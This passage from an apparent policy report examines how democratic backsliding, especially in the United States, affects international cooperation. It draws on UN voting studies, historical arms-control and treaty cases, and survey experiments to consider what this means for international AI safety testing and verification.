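Gordon's University of Chicago thesis, *The Domestic Threat to the LIO* (2025), supports the first expectation. (LIO stands for the liberal international order, the institutions that Western democracies built after 1945.) Gordon sorted states by both their level of democracy and its recent change, and found that their votes and speeches followed the level more closely. On this account, backsliders are not a separate category. Autocracies voted for resolutions less often and spoke more about non-interference in their internal affairs. Beyond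 that, states' conduct was inconsistent, and Gordon read this as self-interest rather than a rejection of liberal values.

Meyerrose and Nooruddin tested this directly and reached the opposite conclusion. At every democracy score, the backsliders in their data were more likely than other democracies to vote with autocracies. The result held when they counted as backsliders only countries whose score had fallen by at least 0.2.

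A third set of results suggests that a state's initial regime matters as well as the direction of change. Every UN member periodically undergoes a review in which other states recommend improvements to its human rights record, and the government says which recommendations it accepts. Debre and Sommerer (2024), in *Autocratization and international preferences towards the Liberal International Order*, found that states moving away from democracy accepted more recommendations overall than states with stable regimes, which they interpreted as an attempt to look respectable. Among democracies, however, those in decline accepted fewer than the stable ones. That fits Meyerrose and Nooruddin better than Gordon, although a government can easily accept a recommendation without carrying it out.

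The evidence on human rights diplomacy therefore tends to suggest that the direction of regime change matters for democracies in decline. However, Gordon's thesis shows that this pattern depends on how a researcher classifies countries and which votes the researcher treats as important.

### Following the rules in an emergency

COVID-19 strained governments' legal commitments everywhere at once. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights lets a government suspend some of those rights in an emergency if it formally notifies the UN. The suspension, called a derogation, must be temporary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and it can't cover certain rights, such as freedom from torture. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) compares 139 countries week by week from March 2020 to June 2021.

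The odds that a backsliding state would file a derogation were nearly four times those of other states, with a 93% probability that the true difference was above zero. Governments that were weakening democracy were thus more willing than others to use the official procedure. What they did next varied:

| Estimated chance among backsliding states | With a derogation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| No discriminatory measures | Nearly 100% | 45–53% |
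| No abusive enforcement | 25–45% | 16–21% |
| Major restrictions on the media | 96–100% | 87–92% |

Backsliding governments that notified the UN discriminated less and were more likely to set time limits on their emergency measures. But they restricted the media at least as much as backsliding governments that did not notify it. A government may follow a treaty's procedure and still suppress the reporting that would show whether it respects the treaty's substance. This supports the earlier argument that breaches of AI agreements become harder to discover when the press is weak.

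The study also found that backsliding states violated rights more often, but its choice of measures made some link between the two almost inevitable. It measured backsliding with a V-Dem index of how far each government's pandemic response violated democratic standards, and took its data on abuses from the same V-Dem project. The index also placed Hungary in the low-risk group, even though V-Dem already classed it as an electoral autocracy. The comparison between backsliders that filed derogations and those that didn't is more informative, but the governments that filed may simply have been more conscientious to begin with.

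### From the average state to the United States, and from IOs to AI

Most backsliders in these studies are smaller or developing countries, so their experience may be a poor guide to the United States. A small state that resists scrutiny has to consider its loans, trade and reputation, while the United States pays for much of the system and can often ignore criticism. Meyerrose and Nooruddin counted the United States among the defenders of human rights institutions because their data stop in 2023, but they note that it may since have begun to behave like the backsliders they studied.

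Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that most withdrawals from international organizations are isolated, but that states are more likely to leave after an economically or politically powerful member does. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight more countries left over the next five years. They may have followed Britain's lead or shared its complaints. Either way, an estimate for the average backsliding state could understate the damage if the United States abandoned an AI forum.

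None of the data measure cooperation on AI. Fairley and colleagues counted only formal organizations, so their figures would not include AI summits or the memorandum between the British and American testing institutes. Membership counts would not change if CAISI stopped sending AISI its results, and they do not measure whether a government tells the truth about a test.

The voting studies suggest that a backsliding government would be more likely to resist cooperation that exposes how it treats its opponents. It could still work with its allies to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but it would be much less willing to accept an outside review of how its police use facial recognition. If Washington kept up joint safety testing but began to resist scrutiny of its own agencies' use of AI, backsliding would be a plausible explanation. Nationalism or commercial interest would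 be a better explanation if it resisted only foreign rules for American companies.

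## Agreements that outlasted or ended with a change of regime

Case histories can help show why a particular government stayed in an agreement or left it, which averages across hundreds of international organizations do little to explain. Case histories are especially useful when the agreement predates the change of regime, because the government changed while the terms stayed the same.

Outcomes differed across six well-documented cases. Japan and Germany left arms and security agreements in the 1930s. Greece under military rule and Hungary under Viktor Orbán left or obstructed some international bodies while cooperating in others. Argentina and Brazil worked together more closely as they became democracies. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals despite having different systems of government. By contrast, elected governments that few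 scholars then classed as backsliding took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the United Kingdom out of the European Union.

These cases are better evidence of how a change of regime can affect an agreement than of how often it does. Historians write more about a treaty that collapses than about one that officials quietly apply for forty years, so well-known cases probably exaggerate how often a change of regime ends cooperation. Japan and Germany left their agreements within fifteen months of each other, during the same economic depression, so they should count for less than two independent cases. Most of the agreements concern weapons, where the stakes are higher than in much AI cooperation. Only Hungary is a clear case of backsliding, in which an elected government weakened a democracy over many years. Greece had a coup, and German democracy collapsed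 within months.

### Japan leaves the naval treaty

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the size of their fleets. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. In return for Japan accepting a lower limit, the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

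Japan was partly democratic at the time. Political parties led most cabinets in the 1920s, but the army and navy answered to the emperor rather than to the cabinet. In 1930 the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted a second treaty that extended the limits to smaller warships, although the navy's general staff objected. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. Army officers seized Manchuria in 1931 without the cabinet's approval, and naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932. Admirals led the next two cabinets, and the navy forced out many senior officers who had supported the treaties. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the limits stopped applying to it at the end of 1936.

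The order of events is the best evidence that the change of regime mattered. The treaties' opponents in the Japanese navy lost the argument in 1922 and again in 1930, and won only after violence and forced retirements had removed the people who had overruled them. Many of the treaties' supporters had argued that the ratio restrained the United States more than Japan, since the American economy was far larger and could win any building race.

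Japanese officials disagreed about what the country's interests were, and the change of regime decided whose opinion prevailed. This is true even if, as a realist can argue, those interests had changed. Japan's ambitions in China had grown, and in March 1934 Congress authorised the American navy to build up to the treaty limits, which it had never done.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, governments told one another the size of each new warship, but foreign navies had no right to board the ships and check. Several Japanese heavy cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

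### Germany leaves the League and the disarmament conference

Germany joined the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, in 1926. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, it demanded equal treatment, meaning that other powers should either disarm to the level the Treaty of Versailles had imposed on Germany or let Germany rearm. Franz von Papen's government stopped attending later that year. Germany returned after Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted the principle of equal treatment in December.

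Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and had banned every other party by July. On 14 October he announced that Germany was leaving the World Disarmament Conference and the League of Nations. A month later, 95% of voters approved the decision in a plebiscite that allowed no organised opposition.

Hitler wanted an army for conquest, which no disarmament agreement would have permitted, and his government openly broke the arms limits on Germany. But German objections to those limits predated him. The governments of the 1920s had violated the Treaty of Versailles by secretly training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and Hitler's conservative foreign and defence ministers also favoured leaving the disarmament talks in Geneva.

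Germany had also walked out in 1932 over much the same grievance, but it came back within months, once it received a concession. The comparison helps to show what changed, but it is imperfect because German democracy was already failing in 1932, when Papen had little support in parliament and governed by presidential decree.

### Greece leaves one body and stays in another

Army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against the new government under the European Convention on Human Rights, the main treaty of the Council of Europe. Investigators took evidence from prisoners and concluded that the Greek police had practised torture. In December 1969, as other members of the Council prepared to suspend Greece, the Greek foreign minister announced that his country was leaving it.

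Greece remained in NATO throughout the colonels' rule. The alliance's founding treaty mentions democracy but contains no procedure for expelling a member, and Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance. The United States withheld tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons from Greece until 1970. In 1972, it arranged to base warships near Athens. American officials valued Greek ports for watching the Soviet fleet, and the colonels wanted American weapons and recognition.

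The outcomes most likely differed because the Council of Europe existed partly to judge how governments treated their own people, while NATO existed to deter the Soviet Union. Modern backsliding governments follow a similar pattern at the UN, where they resist scrutiny selectively.

Greece's return to democracy in 1974 is evidence that democracy does not always improve cooperation. The colonels backed a coup in Cyprus that July, Turkey invaded the island, and the Greek regime collapsed. In August the new civilian prime minister, Konstantinos Karamanlis, withdrew Greek forces from NATO's military command because the alliance had not stopped Turkey. Voters' anger over Cyprus gave him a strong reason to reduce military cooperation that the dictatorship had maintained, and the forces returned only in 1980. He did take Greece back into the Council of Europe in November 1974.

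### Hungary obstructs the EU but stays in it

Orbán never tried to take Hungary out of the EU, but he used its rules to block decisions, particularly the requirement that all members agree on foreign policy, admitting new members and parts of the budget. Shortly before Hungary's election, Euronews (2026) reported a count by the political scientist Michal Ovádek of 48 vetoes by member states. Hungary cast 21 of them, and Poland was second with seven.

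The timing of Hungary's vetoes suggests that backsliding was only part of their cause. Orbán began weakening Hungary's checks and balances in 2010, but Ovádek (2025) found that half of the 18 Hungarian vetoes reported by March 2025 had come since October 2023. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led to many more EU decisions on which Orbán disagreed with his partners. The EU had also frozen billions of euros meant for Hungary because of concerns about corruption and the rule of law, which gave him something to bargain for. Backsliding contributed to this second motive because it led to the freeze.

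Veto counts are a rough measure. Ovádek warns in *Tracking EU Member States’ Vetoes* that they include only reported vetoes, and that a government that dislikes a measure can keep quiet when it knows another will block it. The counts also give a veto of a tax law the same weight as a veto of a non-binding statement.

The dispute over a €90 billion loan to Ukraine shows how unreliable Orbán's promises had become. *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto* (Liboreiro, 2026) reports that he endorsed the loan in December 2025 and secured Hungary's exemption from the cost. In February he blocked it anyway, because a damaged pipeline through Ukraine had stopped delivering Russian oil. Other leaders called this blackmail. Péter Magyar's party defeated Orbán on 12 April, Ukraine announced around nine days later that the pipeline was working, and the EU approved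 the loan on 23 April. The election and the repair came so close together that it is unclear which ended the veto.

Hungary's membership of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and genocide, provides cleaner evidence. Shortly after Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, visited Hungary and was not detained despite an ICC warrant, Orbán's government announced that it would leave the court, according to ICTJ's *Hungary’s Parliament Votes to Remain a Member of the International Criminal Court* (2026). Hungary gave official notice on 2 June 2025, and the withdrawal was due to take effect one year later (United Nations, *Hungary*, 2025). The new parliament voted to stay by 133 votes to 37, according to D&T's *Parliament Revokes Hungary's Withdrawal from ICC* (2026). The government cancelled the withdrawal on 29 May 2026, four days before it would have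 taken effect (United Nations, *Hungary*, 2026). If the notice period had been six months, Hungary would have left before its voters could replace the government.

Hungary's new government also quickly ended a two-year veto on repaying EU members for weapons they had sent to Ukraine, which released €6.6 billion at once, according to Euromaidan Press' *Hungary unblocks $7.7 billion in EU arms payments after dropping two-year veto*. In Népszava's *Taking Stock* (2026), a group of Hungarian diplomats and foreign-policy experts reported that Hungary was joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. They judged that Hungary had turned towards the West, but not yet completely.

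Some of Hungary's interests stayed the same after its government changed. Magyar would support opening membership talks with Ukraine only if ethnic Hungarians there gained better rights. He obtained an agreement after three weeks of negotiations (Jones, 2026, *Ukraine moves closer to EU accession after Hungary deal*). He still opposed fast-track membership and wanted a binding referendum in Hungary before Ukraine could join. He bargained with a veto much as Orbán had, but he named a specific demand and dropped his objection to opening talks once Ukraine accepted it.

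The other members had meanwhile learned to work around Orbán. When Hungary blocked the EU from leading a UN resolution on monitoring human rights in Russia in 2022, the other 26 governments presented it themselves, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban Is Gone. Now the EU Unanimity Rule Should Go Too* (2026). Punishing Hungary was harder because a single ally could protect it. Suspending a member's voting rights requires every other member to agree, according to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs.

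### Argentina and Brazil open their nuclear sites

Argentina and Brazil both developed ways to enrich uranium in the 1970s and 1980s, partly at plants that no foreign inspector could visit. Enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and each country had reason to wonder which the other wanted. Today, inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear sites under ABACC, an agency the two governments created in 1991. Elected civilians had replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, so people often cite the case as a success for democracy.

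But relations had started to improve under military rule. In 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river. The next year João Figueiredo, the general who governed Brazil, visited Buenos Aires and signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation with the Argentine junta. The two countries' nuclear energy commissions began to exchange materials and technical knowledge. Before Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, its last military president told Figueiredo.

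Rodrigo Mallea, Matias Spektor and Nicholas Wheeler published an oral history of nuclear cooperation between Argentina and Brazil in 2015, based on a meeting of former officials from both countries. The participants said the rivalry had been milder than outsiders supposed. Both governments also resented American-led restrictions on nuclear exports, which gave them a reason to cooperate unrelated to democracy.

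The generals who had ruled Argentina and Brazil exchanged advance notice and uranium, but the elected presidents were the first to open their countries' most secret nuclear sites to each other. Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina invited his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Sarney showed Alfonsín a Brazilian navy enrichment site the following year. Both presidents also wanted to limit their armed forces' power, and an outside inspector made it harder for officers to run their own nuclear programme.

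Technical staff gave the relationship continuity. Rex Nazaré Alves led Brazil's nuclear energy commission from 1982 to 1990, so Argentine officials dealt with the same person before and after the generals left power. ABACC has also outlasted a decline in Brazilian democracy that V-Dem recorded under Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022. Bolsonaro was openly hostile to Argentina's president for much of that time, but the two countries' inspectors kept checking each other's sites.

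### Washington and Moscow limit nuclear weapons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to NATO, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles by the treaty's 1991 deadline. The Soviet Union, a one-party state, had agreed to give up 1,846 of them, more than twice as many as the 846 given up by the United States.

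Inspection made this possible. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, each side declared its missiles, let the other count them, and allowed inspectors to watch their destruction and monitor the gates of a former missile factory around the clock. The United States set up a permanent On-Site Inspection Agency to do the work. A total ban also made the inspectors' task easier, because finding a single banned missile after the deadline proved a violation. Under a numerical limit, they would also have needed to know how many other missiles existed.

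Domestic change in the Soviet Union played some part. Earlier Soviet leaders had treated foreign inspectors as spies, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections while he was loosening controls on the press and political debate. Still, the United States did not wait for the Soviet Union to become a democracy before agreeing to the treaty. The treaty also survived the Soviet collapse in 1991, when Russia and other former Soviet republics took over its obligations.

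The routine inspections ended in 2001 because the treaty provided for only 13 years of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. American officials later said that Russia began testing a banned missile in the late 2000s. The State Department found Russia in violation every year from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia replied that the treaty allowed the missile's range and accused the United States of violations of its own. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2019. The inspections covered declared sites, so they might well have missed a new missile, but after they ended the two sides had fewer ways to settle a dispute about one.

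New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year and required both to exchange data twice a year. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (*The American Journal of International Law*, 2023) describes the treaty's last years. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications. They had stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume, complaining that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and his foreign ministry cited American support for Ukraine.

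The limits mostly held after inspections stopped. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits after the suspension, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. American intelligence could still monitor by satellite, and neither side had planned or budgeted for a much larger force. Mutual interest can therefore preserve a limit for some time after inspections stop, at least when outsiders can see most of what it covers.

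New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year without inspections. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not accept the offer before the treaty expired. That day, he called the treaty badly negotiated and asked for a new one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reported that Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, thought an informal extension without inspections would have been largely symbolic, though it might have added a little predictability.

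American backsliding is a poor explanation for this ending, because the inspections stopped and Russia suspended the treaty years before the American democracy score fell steeply in 2025. The war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal, which no treaty limits, are better explanations. American funding cuts may still make a replacement harder. The Federation of American Scientists notes that cuts at the State Department and two other agencies have left the United States with less capacity to carry one out.

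The treaty's history also shows that an unrelated dispute can end technical cooperation. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly kept arms control separate from their other disputes. Russia now refuses to do so, and China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The transatlantic talks on electronic evidence stalled in much the same way.

Little has replaced New START. In August 2026 a source told Kommersant that the United States and Russia were holding no talks on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen eight days later, they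 promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Elected governments also leave

George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. He wanted to build such defences against countries like North Korea, and he thought Russia too weak to respond. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, but Bush did not ask Congress before leaving it. Thirty-two members of the House sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case. The exit took effect in June 2002, after the six months' notice the treaty required.

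American democracy was not in serious decline by most measures at the time, yet the president could end a thirty-year-old treaty alone. Presidents' freedom to leave treaties therefore predates the recent weakening of Congress. The damage was limited at first. Russia declared itself no longer bound by another arms treaty the day after the withdrawal took effect, but Bush and Putin had signed a new agreement to reduce warheads three weeks earlier.

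Brexit ended far more agreements at once, even though Britain's courts and Parliament could restrain ministers throughout. Those checks did help hold Britain to its withdrawal agreement with the EU. In September 2020 a British minister admitted that a proposed law would break that agreement "in a specific and limited way". The House of Lords removed the offending clauses, the EU began legal action, and the government dropped the clauses in December after reaching a settlement with Brussels.

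Britain later resumed some cooperation, rejoining Horizon, the EU's research programme, in 2024. It had copied most EU law into its own when it left, and still applies a version of the EU's privacy rules, so companies can send personal data from the EU to Britain without special safeguards.

These two exits are consistent with the statistical finding that democracies are no less likely than other states to withdraw from international organizations. Bush and Theresa May, the prime minister who began Britain's exit, both gave proper notice. The Japanese government also did so in 1934, so the lawfulness of an exit is weak evidence of its cause.

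### What went with survival, and how much applies to AI

In most of the partnerships that survived, both sides faced a threat they took seriously. Fear of the Soviet Union kept Greece in NATO, and fear of nuclear war kept Washington and Moscow talking through changes of leader and system. Argentina and Brazil feared an arms race that neither could easily afford. Japan and Germany, by contrast, came under leaders who wanted the weapons that the agreements forbade. As realists would expect, shared fear also gives rivals a reason to cooperate on the AI dangers they have in common, but not on the race for the lead.

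Inspection helped to start agreements between governments that distrusted each other, but it could not keep them alive once one side wanted out. Russia ended the New START inspections simply by refusing them. How far AI inspections could succeed depends partly on how many places inspectors would need to visit. Suppose that a state has 40 large data centres and secretly runs forbidden training in two of them, and that inspectors visit ten a year, chosen at random. The chance that they visit at least one of the two is

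1 − (30 × 29) / (40 × 39) = 0.44

If the inspectors make a new selection each year, the chance of detection rises to 83% over three years, which might be enough to deter cheating. If the state could hide the work in two of 400 sites, the chance would be only 5% a year. These figures are illustrative, but they show why verification is much better at detecting AI training that needs a few enormous data centres than at detecting smaller projects.

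AI inspectors would also have a harder job on site than missile inspectors, who can recognize a banned missile by looking at it. A chip that trains a dangerous model looks the same as one that trains a harmless model, so inspectors would need records of what the chips had done and some way to know that nobody had altered those records. They could confirm that a missile had been destroyed, but destroying one copy of a model's weights would prove very little, because anyone with access could have made other copies.

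Technical staff seem to have helped most when they regularly worked together. Argentine and Brazilian officials already knew one another when their governments were still distrustful, and ABACC gave their successors a permanent reason to meet. AISI and CAISI could play a similar role if their testers worked side by side on the same models. But experts have limited power to protect a partnership. American and Russian inspectors had carried out hundreds of visits under New START, but their experience did not matter once Putin decided to stop. AI testers can also leave for much better-paid jobs, which few nuclear inspectors could do, so their personal ties might not last as long.

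Agreements embedded in law were slower and harder to leave. Hungary remained subject to the EU's courts and depended on its money even while Orbán denounced Brussels. In 2024 the EU's highest court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each day it went on breaking asylum law, and when Hungary didn't pay, the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. The same legal system protects the AI Act, which will matter if the Act comes into conflict with national laws such as Hungary's on facial recognition. The memorandum between the British and American testing institutes has no comparable protection.

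The Hungarian case also suggests that a long notice period is useful when an election might bring back a cooperative government. That lesson is hard to apply to AI. Japan had to observe the naval limits for two more years after giving notice, which mattered because a battleship took about four years to build, but two years is long enough for several generations of AI models. A one-year notice period might be a reasonable compromise for an AI agreement, especially if the partners had to keep sharing safety information during it.

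None of these features was sufficient on its own. ABACC, the partnership that survived political change best, combined a shared worry with mutual inspection, permanent staff and treaties that bound both countries. New START had much the same features, but by the time it failed, its two members were arming opposite sides in a war.

| Agreement | Political change | What happened to cooperation | Inspections | Best-supported explanation |
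|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (Japan) | Military influence replaced party cabinets after 1932 | Japan gave notice in 1934 and left at the end of 1936 | None | The treaty's opponents removed those who had overruled them |
| League of Nations and disarmament conference (Germany) | Hitler built a dictatorship in 1933 | Germany left both that October | None in force by then | Hitler wanted to rearm, and older grievances made leaving popular |
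| Council of Europe and NATO (Greece) | Officers ruled from 1967 to 1974 | Greece left the first and stayed in the second | Human rights investigation by the Council of Europe | One body judged the regime, the other met a shared threat |
| EU and International Criminal Court (Hungary) | Backsliding from 2010, new government in 2026 | Hungary obstructed the EU, then cancelled its exit from the court | EU monitoring and courts | Dependence on the EU prevented exit, and an election reversed course |
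| Nuclear cooperation (Argentina and Brazil) | Military rule ended in 1983 and 1985 | Cooperation began in 1980 and deepened into ABACC in 1991 | Mutual, from 1991 | Shared interests started it, and elected presidents opened secret sites |
| INF Treaty (United States and Soviet Union, then Russia) | The Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia later became more authoritarian | The treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles and ended in 2019 | Extensive until 2001 | Both sides first gained from it, then Washington accused Moscow of cheating |
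| New START (United States and Russia) | Russia became more authoritarian, and US checks weakened in 2025 | Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in 2026 | Up to 18 a year for each side | The war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal |
| ABM Treaty (United States) | Ordinary change of government | The United States left in 2002 | Satellites only | Bush wanted missile defences, and no law required Congress's consent |
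| EU membership (Britain) | None, voters chose to leave in 2016 | Britain left in 2020 and later rejoined some programmes | EU monitoring and courts until exit | Voters' preferences, with courts and Parliament still able to restrain ministers |

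## How allied publics, intelligence services and courts respond to backsliding

Since January 2025, America's allies have watched Congress lose power to the president. They have also faced American tariffs, and Denmark has faced a threat to its territory. If allies cooperate less with the United States, they could be reacting to backsliding itself or to the harm American policy has done them. Backsliding should make them warier even of an administration that treats them well, but if the cause is harm, a president with few checks could regain their cooperation by dropping the tariffs.

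Carothers (2026) argues in *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, that democratic erosion is itself undercutting four elements of American power and that the effects will probably last. Carothers mentions the bonds that democracy can create between like-minded countries, but accepts that scholars have not settled how a country's political system affects its power.

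Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, emphasises foreign policy instead. His foundation, the Alliance of Democracies, runs a yearly poll on how people see other countries. The American net score fell from 22% in 2024 to −16% in 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Global democracy perception of US collapses, behind Russia and China*. Rasmussen told Al-Monitor (2026) that the United States had called the transatlantic relationship into question, imposed widespread tariffs and threatened to invade an ally's territory. The details of the poll tend to support him. Vietnam, Algeria and Cameroon were among the countries where opinion of the United States fell furthest in the past year. People in a one-party state like Vietnam seem unlikely to have changed their minds because Congress had stopped investigating the president. China scored 7% despite being a closed autocracy.

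*Global Public Opinion on US Leadership in 2025* (Goldsmith 2026) compares approval of American leaders over two decades, using more than 2.6 million Gallup interviews. Approval fell substantially in the first year of Trump's second term, but only to slightly below its levels in his first term and under George W. Bush. Bush became unpopular abroad largely because of the Iraq war, at a time when most measures showed no serious decline in American democracy. Goldsmith found some evidence that democratic erosion and cuts to foreign aid contributed to the fall in 2025.

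The tariffs and the weakening of Congress happened at the same time, so polls cannot separate their effects well. An experiment can isolate the effect of reading about backsliding, because researchers randomly choose who reads about it while everyone in the study lives with the same tariffs.

### People think less of the United States but still want to work with it

*Democratic Backsliding Damages Favorable U.S. Image Among the Global Public* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 11,810 people in 12 countries. Yusaku Horiuchi described them in a March 2025 talk, which the Munk School summarises under the same title. Some participants read the executive summary of an invented report on the decline of American democracy, while others read a neutral text. Those who read about the decline had a less favourable opinion of the United States afterwards, and the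 difference was statistically significant.

The second experiment tested whether any bad news about America would have the same effect by giving another group a report on American economic decline. That report did not significantly change their opinion of the country, so people seem to have reacted to the news about democracy in particular.

The third experiment, in Japan, South Korea and India, added policy questions on economic relations between the United States and China, the war in Ukraine, Taiwan, and two security partnerships, the Quad and AUKUS. Participants who read about backsliding again liked the United States less, but their support for its policies barely changed. Goldsmith said in ANU's *Can America remain a superpower with its reputation under fire?*, an article from before the 2024 election, that there was little evidence that the damage to the United States' reputation improved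 the standing of Germany, Russia or China.

This is fairly good evidence against a large effect on cooperation, but a small one could have gone undetected. If a study compares two groups of 1,500 people, and about half of each supports a policy, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 3.6 percentage points. If news lowered support by two points, a study of that size would usually not detect the change. Goldsmith and colleagues also call this part of their analysis exploratory, meaning they did not design it in advance to test a specific prediction.

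### Why intelligence sharing came out differently

The same news did reduce support for a riskier kind of cooperation. *Democratic Backsliding Damages Foreign Public Support for Security Cooperation* (Inouye, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 6,000 people in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes partnership. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and methods before collecting the data. Participants who learned of backsliding in a partner country were consistently less willing to share intelligence with it.

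Two of the four researchers, Horiuchi and Kelly Matush, also worked on the earlier study, and the new paper explains why the results differ. The earlier questions concerned dangers that depend little on a partner's democracy. China's threat to Taiwan, for example, is much the same whether or not Congress can restrain the president. Intelligence sharing is more vulnerable to backsliding because it depends on trust, the partner's procedures for handling secrets and shared values about how to use them.

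The explanation is plausible, but the two studies differed in other ways. People in three Asian countries answered the earlier policy questions. Two of those countries are close to North Korea and China, and their people may feel that they have no alternative to American protection. The 12-country study was complete before Trump's second term, while the intelligence paper appeared ten months into it, when a report of American backsliding may have seemed more believable or more alarming. To rule out these other explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people, at the same time, about both intelligence and a policy such as AUKUS.

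*Reactions to US liberal democratic decay* (Turnbull-Dugarte, Grahn and colleagues, 2025) reports a British experiment in which a representative sample of 2,993 people read news articles about the United States. The articles described either restrictions on civil liberties or attacks on minority rights, and blamed either the executive or the courts. Readers became less willing to collaborate with the United States in general, more inclined to put other democracies first, and less likely to regard the United States as a democracy.

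Attacks on minority rights had the clearest effect on willingness to collaborate. This fits poorly with the view that people react to backsliding itself, since restrictions on civil liberties are closer to what the term usually means. Some readers may simply have disliked the American government's treatment of gay and transgender people, and a government can adopt such policies without weakening any check on its power.

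Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues found a similar effect outside the laboratory, using a large European survey that was under way on 24 June 2022, when the US Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion. Among 32,080 respondents in 35 countries, those interviewed after the ruling had a lower opinion of the United States than those interviewed before it. The ruling was unpopular in much of Europe, but it came from an independent court and returned the question to elected legislatures. Foreigners can therefore think less of a country because of a policy they find unjust, even when its institutions are working as designed.

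### Is sharing AI models and threat data like sharing intelligence?

If Inouye and colleagues are right about why intelligence is different, the effect of backsliding on AI cooperation should depend on what a partner could do with the material being shared.

Of the information governments share about AI, threat data is the most like intelligence. When a government learns that hackers are using an AI model to write malware, a useful warning to an ally might include account details, private messages and the technique that exposed the group. The ally could use these to pursue someone who had done nothing wrong, or could leak them and alert the hackers. Either way, the sender cannot take the information back. Intelligence services have the same worries about naming a suspect or revealing a source.

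A finished test result carries less risk. A report finding that a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen names no suspects, and the police could hardly use it against the opposition. It could be dangerous if it included the model's answers, but a tester can leave those out and share only the conclusion. The test methods are more sensitive, because a partner could misuse methods for finding software flaws.

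Copies of unreleased models would be at least as sensitive as most intelligence, since a copy that was stolen or carelessly leaked could end up beyond anyone's control. But companies own most of these models and set the terms on which a body like AISI may examine them. Voters in an allied country have less say over those terms than over what their own intelligence agencies share with Washington.

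News of backsliding should therefore reduce public support for exchanging threat data more than support for exchanging test results. A survey could easily test this, although many participants would need an explanation of what the testers do to answer meaningfully.

### What surveys cannot show about governments

Unlike a survey participant, a minister deciding whether to reject intelligence sharing has to consider what the country would lose. According to CSIS (2025), a Washington think-tank, allies that share poorly may be slow to notice a danger, may plan for a crisis using conflicting assessments, and may collect the same information twice while missing something else. As an example of the benefits of sharing, Washington Monthly (2025) describes how American and Australian police secretly ran an encrypted phone service that criminals used for years, an operation that led to more than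 800 arrests in 2021.

Voters also rarely know what their intelligence services share, so they can seldom punish a government for sharing too much. Public opinion probably matters less for a data feed between two agencies than for a treaty that parliament has to approve or a contract that gives an American company a country's health records.

Experiments can also understate the effect of backsliding. They measure the effect of one more report on people who may have read dozens already, and the participants given the neutral text have seen the same headlines. Experiments can also overstate the lasting effect, because a change of opinion measured minutes after reading may not last until the next week. In a June 2026 presentation that cited the intelligence experiment, Goldsmith concluded that there was limited evidence that public opinion made countries less willing to cooperate with the United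 States.

### Intelligence services hold some things back

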